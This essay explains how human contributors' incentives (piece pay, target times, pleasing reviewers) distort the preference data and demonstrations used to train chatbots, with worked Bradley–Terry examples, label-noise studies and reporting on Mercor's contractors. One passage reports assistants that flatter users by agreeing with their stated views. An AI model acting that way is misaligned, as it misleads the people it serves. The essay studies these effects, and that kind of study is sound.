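# How contributors' own incentives distort human feedback and demonstrations for AI training

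## Who supplies human data and what they are paid for

Developers train AI models partly on human data, which people write or judge specifically for training. A chatbot such as ChatGPT first learns to continue text from enormous quantities of existing writing, and human data then shapes how it answers. For example, a lawyer might write a good reply to a question about a lease, or read two of the model's replies and pick the better one. The people who supply this data are its contributors. The collector is the company or research team that commissions the data and decides on pay, rules and checks.

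Most contributors want the money, and many also want to finish quickly, keep their place on the project, win a prize or impress colleagues. A few want to push the model in some direction. Any aim other than giving an accurate judgment or a good demonstration is a second goal. Second goals are ordinary and mostly blameless, but they matter because a model learns from whatever the contributor recorded, and the record seldom shows why they recorded it.

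### Demonstrations and preferences

A demonstrator is a contributor who performs a task or writes an answer for a model to imitate, and the result is called a demonstration. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model the request and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each successive word of the demonstrator's answer a little more probable. After enough examples, the model copies whatever the demonstrations have in common, which may include habits nobody meant to teach.

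Preference data comes from raters, contributors who compare or score a model's outputs. A rater looks at two or more answers, and the collector stores which one the rater chose. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, that judging is much easier than writing, since people who cannot yet produce a good answer can often pick the stronger of a pair. A more basic reason to collect choices is that nobody can write a formula for the clearer explanation or the kinder tone, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Raters' choices stand in for that formula, which is why Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy.

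Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train the chatbot. Developers first train a separate reward model on the preference data to predict how highly people would rate an output. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Supervised fine-tuning usually happens before the choices are collected, which gives raters passable answers to compare.

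### From a rater's screen to a changed model

In a hypothetical case, an employment lawyer working as a rater compares two answers to a user's question about whether a firm may dismiss someone on sick leave. Answer A is long, confident and neatly laid out. The lawyer picks Answer B, which is short and mentions an exception that A leaves out.

The interface determines how the lawyer can express that. Lambert shows an eight-point scale from the early Claude models, which doesn't allow ties, and a five-point scale that does. Almost all developers then reduce the response to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a hesitant preference for B usually counts as much as an emphatic one.

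The reward model gives every answer a score. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of A and B. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores, connects them with the rater's choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three.

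Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 2 and B at 1. It therefore gives A a 73% chance of being picked and B, the lawyer's actual pick, a 27% chance. Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. That penalty is about 1.31 here, and would have been 0.31 if the lawyer had picked A. Training raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to the error of 0.73. A vote for A would have moved the scores the other way, in proportion to an error of only 0.27, so surprising choices change the reward model most.

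Because every score comes from the same parameters, the push also changes the scores of answers that no rater has seen. It might raise the scores of short answers, or of answers that mention exceptions, depending on what the lawyer's choice has in common with the rest of the data.

In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new questions and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, which skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same kind of human comparisons, such as the lawyer's.

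The formula has no term for why the rater chose a response. The lawyer may have picked B for the exception, or because a reviewer complained about long answers last week, but the effect on the scores is the same. Lambert makes the related point that the single score ends up mixing helpfulness and honesty with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the interface.

### The expert workforce of 2026

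For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who now do this work. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell training data, had earlier hired thousands of people to write and grade the answers that made ChatGPT fluent. By early 2025, people in the industry had begun to worry that training on such grades produced chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, since a computer can test code. AI companies set out to create tests for other fields, and they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

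The work has split into specialised tasks. Some contributors write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer contains. Others grade the rubrics, or use them to grade a chatbot. Someone else writes the "golden output", an ideal answer that satisfies the rubric and is effectively a demonstration. Another contributor may have to write out every step towards that answer as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself. Collectors also pay for "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail. Rubrics fall between demonstrations and preference data. One contributor writes down a judgment that other people apply to many answers, so a biased rubric can do more harm than a single biased rating.

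Three 19-year-olds founded the start-up Mercor in 2023. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and described a network of more than five million experts. That is the company's own figure, and Mercor told Dzieza that only around 30,000 people worked there each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also reports 30,000 contractors, who share more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

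Advertised rates look quite different. Recruiters offer attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offers financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour, with possible bonuses, to audit how a model builds portfolios and plans retirements. At $100 an hour, a contributor would earn $133 in an hour and twenty minutes. Most contributors therefore either earn far less per hour than the experts in the advertisements or get few hours, and Dzieza's interviews suggest some of both.

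Many contributors cannot easily quit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor was the only source of income for a former television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris. Losing a project is serious for someone in that position, which strengthens any second goal connected with keeping it.

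Mercor nominally pays the contributors in Dzieza's account by the hour, but tasks have target times. Software called Insightful tracked Chris's work to the second, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris saw colleagues mention in the project's chat that they had overrun a target, and the next day they were gone. After that, Chris began switching the tracker off and finishing slow tasks without pay. When paid hours stop at the target and contributors finish the work unpaid, the hourly wage is in effect a price per task. Another contributor, a retail expert, saw the target for one kind of task drop from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If the hourly rate stayed the same, the most a contributor could earn from each task fell by more than half. Companies reply that they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch contributors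 who use a chatbot to do the work.

Contributors find out little about what their work is for. They know the customer only as "the client" and the project by a codename, and if they identify the customer, their contracts forbid them to tell even their own colleagues. Because other people review their finished tasks, contributors may have a fair idea of what annoys a reviewer without knowing what helps the model. Managers do not always explain. Chris describes asking for guidance and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment".

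Projects also stop without warning. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project in which some 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It had told them the project would run to the end of the year. It then invited them to another project at $16 an hour, which they found to be the same job. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports the same sequence and gives the projects' codenames, Musen and Nova. On Surge AI's platform, people log in one day and find no tasks. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that she worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026 and was dismissed from every one.

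Some of this instability starts with the AI companies. When a company finds its model weak in chemistry, it orders data, and a vendor such as Mercor recruits the chemists. Work then pauses while the company checks whether the data helped. If the next order has requirements that take longer to meet, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and it cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Lambert, who once commissioned human data at the AI company Hugging Face, describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

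Dzieza's evidence is testimony about working conditions, mostly given under pseudonyms. It shows what contributors stand to lose, but it does not measure how much the pressure changed their answers. Outsiders can rarely measure this, because collectors seldom publish the data or the instructions used to collect it.

### Stated judgment and real judgment

The answer the lawyer records on the screen is their stated judgment. Their real judgment is what they would conclude with adequate effort and nothing to gain from a particular answer. A second goal does harm by making the stated judgment differ from the real one.

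This defines real judgment by a hypothetical, and Lambert gives reasons to doubt that the hypothetical always has one answer. Preferences change during and after labelling and depend on framing, and the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things. The definition probably still works if it compares the same person's answers to the same question, framed the same way, with and without a stake in the answer. The question matters because a rater who follows the collector's guidelines over personal taste is answering what the collector asked, so the answer isn't distorted.

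Nobody can observe a real judgment directly, so measuring the gap requires a proxy. One option is to show the lawyer the same pair again in private, for a flat fee, and promise that no reviewer will see the answer. This removes the reason to please anyone, but it also removes much of the reason to try, and a careless answer may be no closer to the real judgment than a strategic one. Some contributors will also not believe the promise, especially if their computers run tracking software.

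Choices people make in their own work are less artificial. If the lawyer puts answer B into a letter to a client, that is decent evidence that they think B is better. But the lawyer may have other goals here too, choosing cautious wording because it protects the firm, or familiar wording because a senior partner insists on it. Raters also compare many things that never come up in most people's jobs, such as the two poems about an optimistic goldfish in Lambert's lecture.

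Later events sometimes show whether an answer was right, as when a court rules on the sick-leave exception or a program crashes. Such outcomes are strong evidence of accuracy but not of sincerity, because a careful lawyer can give an honest answer that turns out to be wrong, and a rater who copies the majority can be right without having judged anything. Dzieza also points out that few activities outside programming give such clear results.

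The easiest substitute is to show the lawyer the same pair a month later, with A and B in the opposite order. If the answer changes, the lawyer was probably careless or the question was close, though an honest rater may also have had a change of mind, which is to be expected on Lambert's account of drifting preferences. A consistent answer is only limited evidence of care, because someone who always picks the longer reply without reading it is also consistent.

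It helps that these stand-ins fail in different ways. If the lawyer picks A when a reviewer is watching but B both in private and at the office, neither skimming nor office politics explains the pattern very well.

A bad or contested label can also come from ignorance or honest disagreement rather than a second goal. Suppose the lawyer had picked A, the answer without the exception. The lawyer might never have heard of the exception, might honestly think it too rare to mention, or might want to please a reviewer who likes long answers. The collector stores the same "A" in every case. An ignorant lawyer would switch to B on learning about the exception, and a strategic one would switch if there were no reviewer to please. A lawyer who honestly disagrees would still pick A under both conditions. Lambert leaves open whether such disagreement is noise or signal.

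These categories overlap in practice. An expert given half the necessary time makes a novice's mistakes, so haste can look like lack of skill. And a collector who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority gives honest dissenters a second goal of guessing what the majority will say.

### Assessment, piece pay and performance for peers

Many of the incentives that affect human data come from how contributors are assessed and paid. In an assessment, a grade decides whether the contributor gets in, stays or moves up, so the contributor benefits from working out what the grader wants to see. Under piece pay, income depends on the number of items that pass, so the contributor gains by spending the least time that will still get an item through. Mercor's target times give hourly contributors a similar incentive.

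Experts can be motivated to impress their peers even when they aren't paid. An expert whose colleagues will read the answer, or whose name will appear on a prize list, may try to protect their reputation by choosing an impressive answer over a correct one or a difficult question over a useful one.

In a single job, contributors may have to get their work past a reviewer, meet a deadline and look respectable to fellow professionals. For example, on the projects that Mercor calls world-building, groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants play a team in their own profession and produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary company. One contributor worked several 16-hour days on such a project.

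## What a model learns when a contributor has a second goal

A rater with a second goal chooses between answers according to r + λg, where r is an answer's quality, g is how well picking it serves the second goal, and λ is the weight the rater gives that goal. But the Bradley–Terry formula used to train the reward model assumes that the rater considers only r.

Suppose the employment lawyer now compares two answers about notice periods. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B has the same content plus a page of citations that help nobody, but the lawyer has noticed that reviewers approve work with plenty of citations. The chance that the lawyer picks A becomes

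P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(r_A − r_B) + λ(g_A − g_B)]))

Training adjusts the scores until they predict how often raters pick A, so with enough data, the gap between the two scores settles at the whole amount in square brackets.

### Careless and strategic raters

If A is truly better by 1.0, a careful lawyer with no second goal picks A 73% of the time, and the reward model learns the correct gap.

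A careless lawyer chooses at random in 40% of the comparisons and judges the rest properly. A then wins 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 64%, of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.57, so the reward model underestimates A's advantage but still scores A higher.

If the lawyer judges every pair carefully but has a second goal that counts 1.5 against A, the total is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. A then wins about 38% of the time, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Reinforcement learning will then push the chatbot towards useless citations.

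Buying more data makes both estimates more precise but doesn't correct either one. The standard error of the learned gap falls from about 0.2 with 100 comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000, so the collector only becomes more confident in the wrong value, 0.57 for careless lawyers or −0.5 for strategic ones. Majority voting corrects the careless lawyers' errors but makes the strategic lawyers' errors worse. When 101 lawyers vote on the pair, A wins more than 99% of the time if they are careless and less than 1% of the time if they are strategic. The collector can't detect the problem from agreement between raters either, because two careless lawyers agree on 54% of such pairs and two strategic ones on 53%.

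Random errors can still distort what the reward model learns. A lawyer who tosses a coin 40% of the time can't pick A more than 80% of the time, however good A is, so the model learns a smaller gap in quality than the real one, and large gaps shrink more than small ones. For example, a habit might improve a chatbot's answer by 4 points on one question and worsen it by 1 point on each of three others, for a net gain of 1 point. From the careless lawyer's choices, the reward model learns a gain of about 1.32 and three losses of about 0.57, for a net loss of about 0.39. It still ranks every pair of answers correctly, but it scores the habit as harmful overall.

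### Shared and opposing goals

So far every lawyer has had the same reviewer, who likes citations. Suppose instead that half of them have a reviewer who dislikes citations just as strongly. A wins 38% of the time in the first group and 92% in the second, which averages to 65%, so the learned gap is 0.62. Opposing goals therefore do about as much damage as carelessness. If half the lawyers have the original reviewer and the rest have no second goal, the gap shrinks to 0.22. With that kind of mix, the ranking reverses only when about 65% of the lawyers have the original reviewer.

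Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to strain on raters. If fatigue or distress affects each rater differently and their judgments still centre on a stable preference, the effects average out as the dataset grows. If bad conditions last for months and tilt judgments in one direction, the tilt remains, even when raters work independently. Shared conditions may also make raters' errors correlate, so that each extra rater adds less information. By the standard formula, 100 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent raters.

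That paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data about raters. It cites better evidence that a bias shared by raters can carry over into a finished model. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's stated views. They also found the corresponding flattery in several commercial assistants. This doesn't show that the raters had a second goal, because some people may sincerely like being agreed with.

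### When a second goal does no harm

A second goal drops out of the formula when both answers serve it equally well. A lawyer who works only for the money, and earns the same whichever answer they pick, has no reason to favour either. A lawyer who clicks at random to finish early makes the feedback less accurate, but doesn't favour any kind of answer. If the lawyer instead saved time by always picking the longer answer, the feedback would favour longer answers.

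A rater's second goal also does fairly little harm when it is unrelated to any feature the model can learn. Suppose the lawyer favours the answer on the left by 1.5, and the software shuffles the order. A gains 1.5 half the time and loses 1.5 the other half, exactly as with the opposing reviewers, and the learned gap is again 0.62. The reward model receives only the text, so it cannot learn the bias towards the left.

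A model can learn raters' bias towards a hidden feature if that feature correlates with a visible one. For example, raters might favour a newer chatbot's output because their manager hopes for progress. The reward model never gets the version number, but if the newer chatbot writes longer answers, the reward model will learn to reward length. Language models can detect length, tone, layout, vocabulary and much else, so the only biases they won't learn are probably those based on things like screen position and time of day.

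A second goal that favors better answers also leaves their ranking unchanged. If the reviewer rewards only citations that support the answer, the lawyer's wish to please may exaggerate the gap between a good answer and a bad one, but it won't put the bad one ahead.

### What label noise does to trained models

Label noise means labels that disagree with a reference researchers treat as the truth. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the usual rate in preference data at 20% to 40%. To measure the damage under controlled conditions, they treated the preferences of a model with 11 billion parameters as the truth. They corrupted a chosen share of its labels, trained a much smaller model on the result, and counted how often the larger model preferred the smaller model's output after training to its output before.

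Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered that win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, each additional ten points lowered it by 20 to 30. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. Half of the careless lawyer's coin tosses land on the answer the lawyer would have picked anyway, so the lawyer's noise rate on this scale is 20%, which is in the range where the damage was mild.

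Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate. All three were unsystematic. One flipped labels uniformly, another made choices more erratic when the answers were close in quality, and the third added random errors to the scores. None of them favoured long or confident answers, so we can't conclude from the experiment that only the rate matters, or tell what the strategic lawyer would do to a model.

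Later work mostly repeats the finding that models tolerate random errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised were 80% accurate on RewardBench, a test of whether they pick the better of two answers. Accuracy was 76% with half the labels randomised, 72% with three quarters, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them. It fell less on safety than on reasoning or difficult conversations. Accuracy also barely changed when there was a systematic shift in how raters used the scale, probably because such a shift doesn't depend on what an answer contains.

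Measuring only accuracy can miss some of the damage from inaccurate feedback. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes training in which annotators also report which of two preferences is stronger. In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, randomly flipping 10% to 50% of those reports weakened the correlation between the learned strengths and the true ones, but changed the model's accuracy at picking the better answer only a little.

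If the rate of random flips is known, developers can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a corrected version of direct preference optimization. Write L(chosen, rejected) for the ordinary training penalty, L(rejected, chosen) for the penalty with the label reversed, and ε for the flip rate:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

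The correction subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. With ε = 0.2, the formula recovers the true gap of 1.0 from the careless lawyer's choices. If a developer mistakes the strategic lawyer for a careless one and applies the same correction, the learned gap goes from −0.5 to about −0.87. The correction treats the minority of choices that favored A as errors, which strengthens the learned preference for B.

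Real disagreement doesn't appear uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human-labelled comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label is reversed depends on the content of the two answers and the relation between them. This is closer to r + λg, because a contributor who wants to please a reviewer also reverses some kinds of pairs more than others. Any such method still has to assume something about what honest choices look like, because a shared bias and a sincere taste can produce the same data.

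### Inferring goals from demonstrations

A demonstrator provides a series of actions rather than a choice between two answers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses these actions to infer the reward the person was pursuing. Most chatbots don't learn from demonstrations this way, because supervised fine-tuning copies them directly without inferring a reward. But IRL is where researchers have worked out most precisely what happens when an algorithm relies on wrong assumptions about the demonstrator.

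Any IRL method needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The simplest is that people always act optimally. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward a person can expect after taking it. β measures how reliably people pick the better option, and is a rough counterpart of effort in economists' models of contracts. Bradley–Terry is the same assumption with two options and β set to 1. Another common assumption, maximal causal entropy, is that people trade off reward against keeping their behaviour varied.

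Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove which errors in these assumptions still leave the inferred reward acceptable, by two standards. The lenient standard requires only that the same behaviour be best under both the inferred reward and the true reward. The strict standard requires that both rewards rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

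The assumption of Boltzmann rationality meets the lenient standard exactly when the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The careless lawyer passes because A is still the most frequent choice, but the strategic lawyer fails. A lawyer with a weaker second goal, one that counts only 0.5 against A, would also pass, since they would choose A 62% of the time. To meet the strict standard, the demonstrator must be Boltzmann-rational about the true reward, and the learner can be wrong only about β. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error.

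*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how close a learner's inferred reward is to the true one. A tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward. So can a tiny mistake about how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future or about how actions change the environment, although a wrong β remains harmless.

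Part of the explanation is that someone who is almost indifferent between two actions takes them almost equally often, so a small change in the frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it counts this as a serious error even though the person would lose little from it. These are also worst-case results. They show that the standard methods can't guarantee a good inference, but not how often they make a bad one. Ruling out implausible rewards in advance may help. Learning the demonstrator's quirks from the same data is harder, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their irrationality.

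A more reassuring result comes from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner chooses the environments in which the demonstrator performs, for example mazes with different walls, so as to learn as much as possible from each demonstration. In an appendix they suppose that the demonstrator pursues a reward slightly different from the true one. Up to constant factors, the learner then falls short of the best possible performance by no more than

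estimation error + the demonstrator's own shortfall

More demonstrations shrink the estimation error roughly in proportion to their number, but they don't correct the demonstrator's shortfall, just as more comparisons didn't correct for the strategic lawyer. Still, the learner performs not much worse than the person it learned from. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because a learner can badly misjudge a person's reward and still perform about as well as that person in familiar environments.

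The result does depend on strong assumptions. The demonstrator's reward must be close to the true one and the same in every environment, so a small λ fits but a large one may not. Both rewards must be weighted sums of features that the learner already knows, and the environments must be small enough to describe completely. Villin and colleagues prove this result rather than test it on people, and the simulated demonstrators in their main experiments pursue the true reward. A lawyer writing model answers for a chatbot meets few of these conditions. (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study a different mismatch, in which the demonstrator is fine but the learner is physically or otherwise unable to copy them.)

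### Showing and doing

Some demonstrators also want to teach, a second goal that collectors would welcome. A cook making dinner may rinse their hands quickly after touching raw chicken, but will wash them slowly and in plain view when teaching a beginner. The teacher chooses actions partly for what the learner will conclude from them, so the second goal, g, is the learner's understanding.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that dates from 2016, model this in two steps. An observer watches a route and works out by Bayes' rule which reward makes that route most likely. The teacher then favours routes that would lead the observer to the right reward:

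P(showing a route, given the reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward, given the route)^α

A larger α means the teacher chooses more deliberately. When two routes reach a goal equally well, the teacher will prefer the one that couldn't be mistaken for a route to somewhere else.

Two experiments tested this, each with about 60 online workers. In one, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others were teaching, and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. In three attempts at a goal, the teachers took the more revealing route 1.8 times on average, compared with about 1.1 for those simply doing the task.

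In the other experiment, some tile colours were safe and others took away points. The performers walked efficiently to the finish. The teachers wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them, revisiting squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for the performers. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes, even though it assumed that everyone was just performing.

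Those people lost no points by teaching, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. An AI contributor with a target time uses up some of that time with every extra explanation. The benefit also depends on the learner drawing inferences, because a system that copies actions directly would learn to pace back and forth over safe tiles.

People don't always teach when asked to. In the game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), most of the people who had to teach by demonstration played for the highest score, and their results didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone. When they did play below their best, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy behind it. A collector who asks for demonstrations may therefore get some that are meant to teach and others that are just attempts at the task, with no labels to distinguish them.

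Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they aren't. In their example, a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass watches a person cross a park. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, concludes that grass is off limits with a probability of two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that grass is off limits. If the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot is far too confident.

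A general proof ranks the four pairings of contributor and learner. From best to worst, with ties possible, they are a teacher with a pedagogic learner, a teacher with a literal learner, a performer with a literal learner, and a performer with a pedagogic learner. The ranking holds because a pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a teacher, a teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal learner as a performer does, and a literal learner is the best response to a performer. Mistaking a teacher for a performer, which produces the second pairing, is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake, which produces the fourth.

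The literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner on the data from the tile experiment, even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and they found some support for this. Yet estimating each person's tendency separately didn't help the pedagogic learner. They also show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals.

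Their proof assumes that demonstrator and learner want the same thing, which is often untrue when the demonstrator has a second goal. Suppose the lawyer fills a sample answer with citations to please the reviewer. A literal learner will infer that citations are somewhat useful, while a pedagogic learner may conclude that the lawyer included them deliberately, as the main point of the lesson. Raters, too, may choose answers for their effect on the model, with or without good intentions.

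## Pay per item: speed, shortcuts and answers written by AI

Under piece pay, any care beyond what the reviewer requires comes out of the contributor's own earnings.

### What careful work costs

Suppose a collector pays the employment lawyer $10 per accepted comparison. Reading both answers and checking the law takes ten minutes, so the lawyer completes six comparisons an hour. If reviewers reject 5% of them, the lawyer earns $57 an hour. Skimming takes four minutes, which allows 15 comparisons an hour. Even if reviewers reject 20% of those, the lawyer earns $120 an hour. Reviewers would have to reject 62% of the skimmed comparisons before careful work paid equally well.

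A rejection can also reduce a worker's future work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, it lowers the worker's approval rating, which many collectors use to decide who may take their tasks. The skimming lawyer gets three rejections an hour and the careful lawyer gets 0.3, so skimming still pays better unless each rejection costs more than about $23 in future pay.

A lawyer who cares only about money will keep speeding up until saving another minute would lose as much money through rejections as it gains. That point depends on what reviewers notice. If they read only the lawyer's written explanation, the lawyer can spend less time reading the answers without losing money, as long as the explanation still looks sound.

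Unpaid time adds to the pressure. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers through 40,903 tasks. They spent a third of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and messaging the people who posted them. The median worker earned $3.76 an hour excluding that time and $2.83 including it. A careful lawyer who lost a third of each hour this way would make $38 an hour instead of $57, and could more than recover the difference by skimming.

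### Effort moves to whatever the collector measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. In the lawyer's case, let v be effort that a reviewer can see, such as writing the explanation, and let c be careful reading, which leaves no trace. The collector pays

pay = fixed wage + β × v

where β is the reward for each unit of visible effort. Suppose both kinds of effort are equally tiring, so that the cost to the lawyer depends only on the total, v + c. An extra unit of v then earns β, while an extra unit of c is just as tiring and earns nothing. Whenever β is above zero, the lawyer does best by putting everything into v. A higher β makes the lawyer work harder, but none of the extra work is reading.

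If β is zero, the lawyer gains nothing by favouring either kind of effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and someone on a flat wage has no reason to divide that work differently from how the employer asks. A flat wage can therefore get better results than a bonus when the employer can't see an important part of the job.

The conclusion changes if one kind of effort helps with the other. If raters have to read both answers to write a convincing explanation, paying them for explanations also rewards reading. This is a good argument for asking raters to justify their choices, though it is weaker now that a chatbot can write the justification.

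Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, ran an experiment that fits the model fairly well. Workers searched graphs of starlight for the brief dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. The researchers simulated the dips so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 356 people to be paid per graph, per mark they drew or per minute. Accuracy didn't affect anyone's pay, and the rates came to about $5 an hour in all three groups.

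| Basis of pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Simulated dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% |

People paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per mark drew about 40% more marks than the others, and more of their marks were wrong. Those paid a wage were the slowest and most accurate.

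The workers behaved better than purely selfish workers would have. The software let them move on after five seconds, but those paid per graph spent an average of 21 seconds on each one. Many workers also quit early because they were unsure their work was good enough. Some feared it would be rejected, and others didn't want to submit bad data.

Piece pay can also work well when bad work is easy to see. Mao and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, which became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Safelite had a policy that discouraged careless fitting. A leaking windscreen is much easier to trace to a careless worker than a preference recorded without reading the answers.

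An hourly wage doesn't always remove the incentive to rush, because a vendor may still set target times like Mercor's. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that a vendor may also set quotas for hourly workers.

### When better pay buys better work

Paying more per item may get more items done without making the work more accurate. In 2009 the researchers Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people at different rates to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. People on higher rates did more of the work but were no more accurate, according to The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, which reports a talk by Watts. Mason and Watts suggested that people judge what the work is worth by the rate they are offered, so higher pay doesn't feel generous. A higher rate also doesn't remove the lawyer's incentive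 to skim. At $20 a comparison, careful work earns $114 an hour and skimming earns $240, so skimming still pays about twice as much.

The way pay is tied to the work seems to matter more than the amount. Mason and Watts found that people put in more effort when they had to finish a whole batch of tasks to get paid than when they were paid for each task.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues studied when a bonus for quality helps. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who weren't.

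Workers who received the extra dollar whatever they did also found 1.3 more mistakes, which is hard to explain if people do only what the bonus requires. Ho, Suri and colleagues think the workers were unsure how good their work had to be to avoid rejection, and tried harder when they had more to lose. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

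The researchers put that uncertainty into a formula. A worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

p × P(base payment | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort the worker needs to produce work of quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. The base payment gives workers a reason to try harder only if they think poor work might be rejected. On this account, vague standards can increase effort, though in AI work they can also lead contributors to put that effort into guessing what a reviewer likes.

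In a follow-up experiment, workers found fewer mistakes when the standard for the bonus was precise. One group could earn the bonus by finding five mistakes and another by finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found, which could never be more than five. The second group found 1.9 more mistakes on average. Its members may have thought they needed more than five, since they didn't know how many the article contained.

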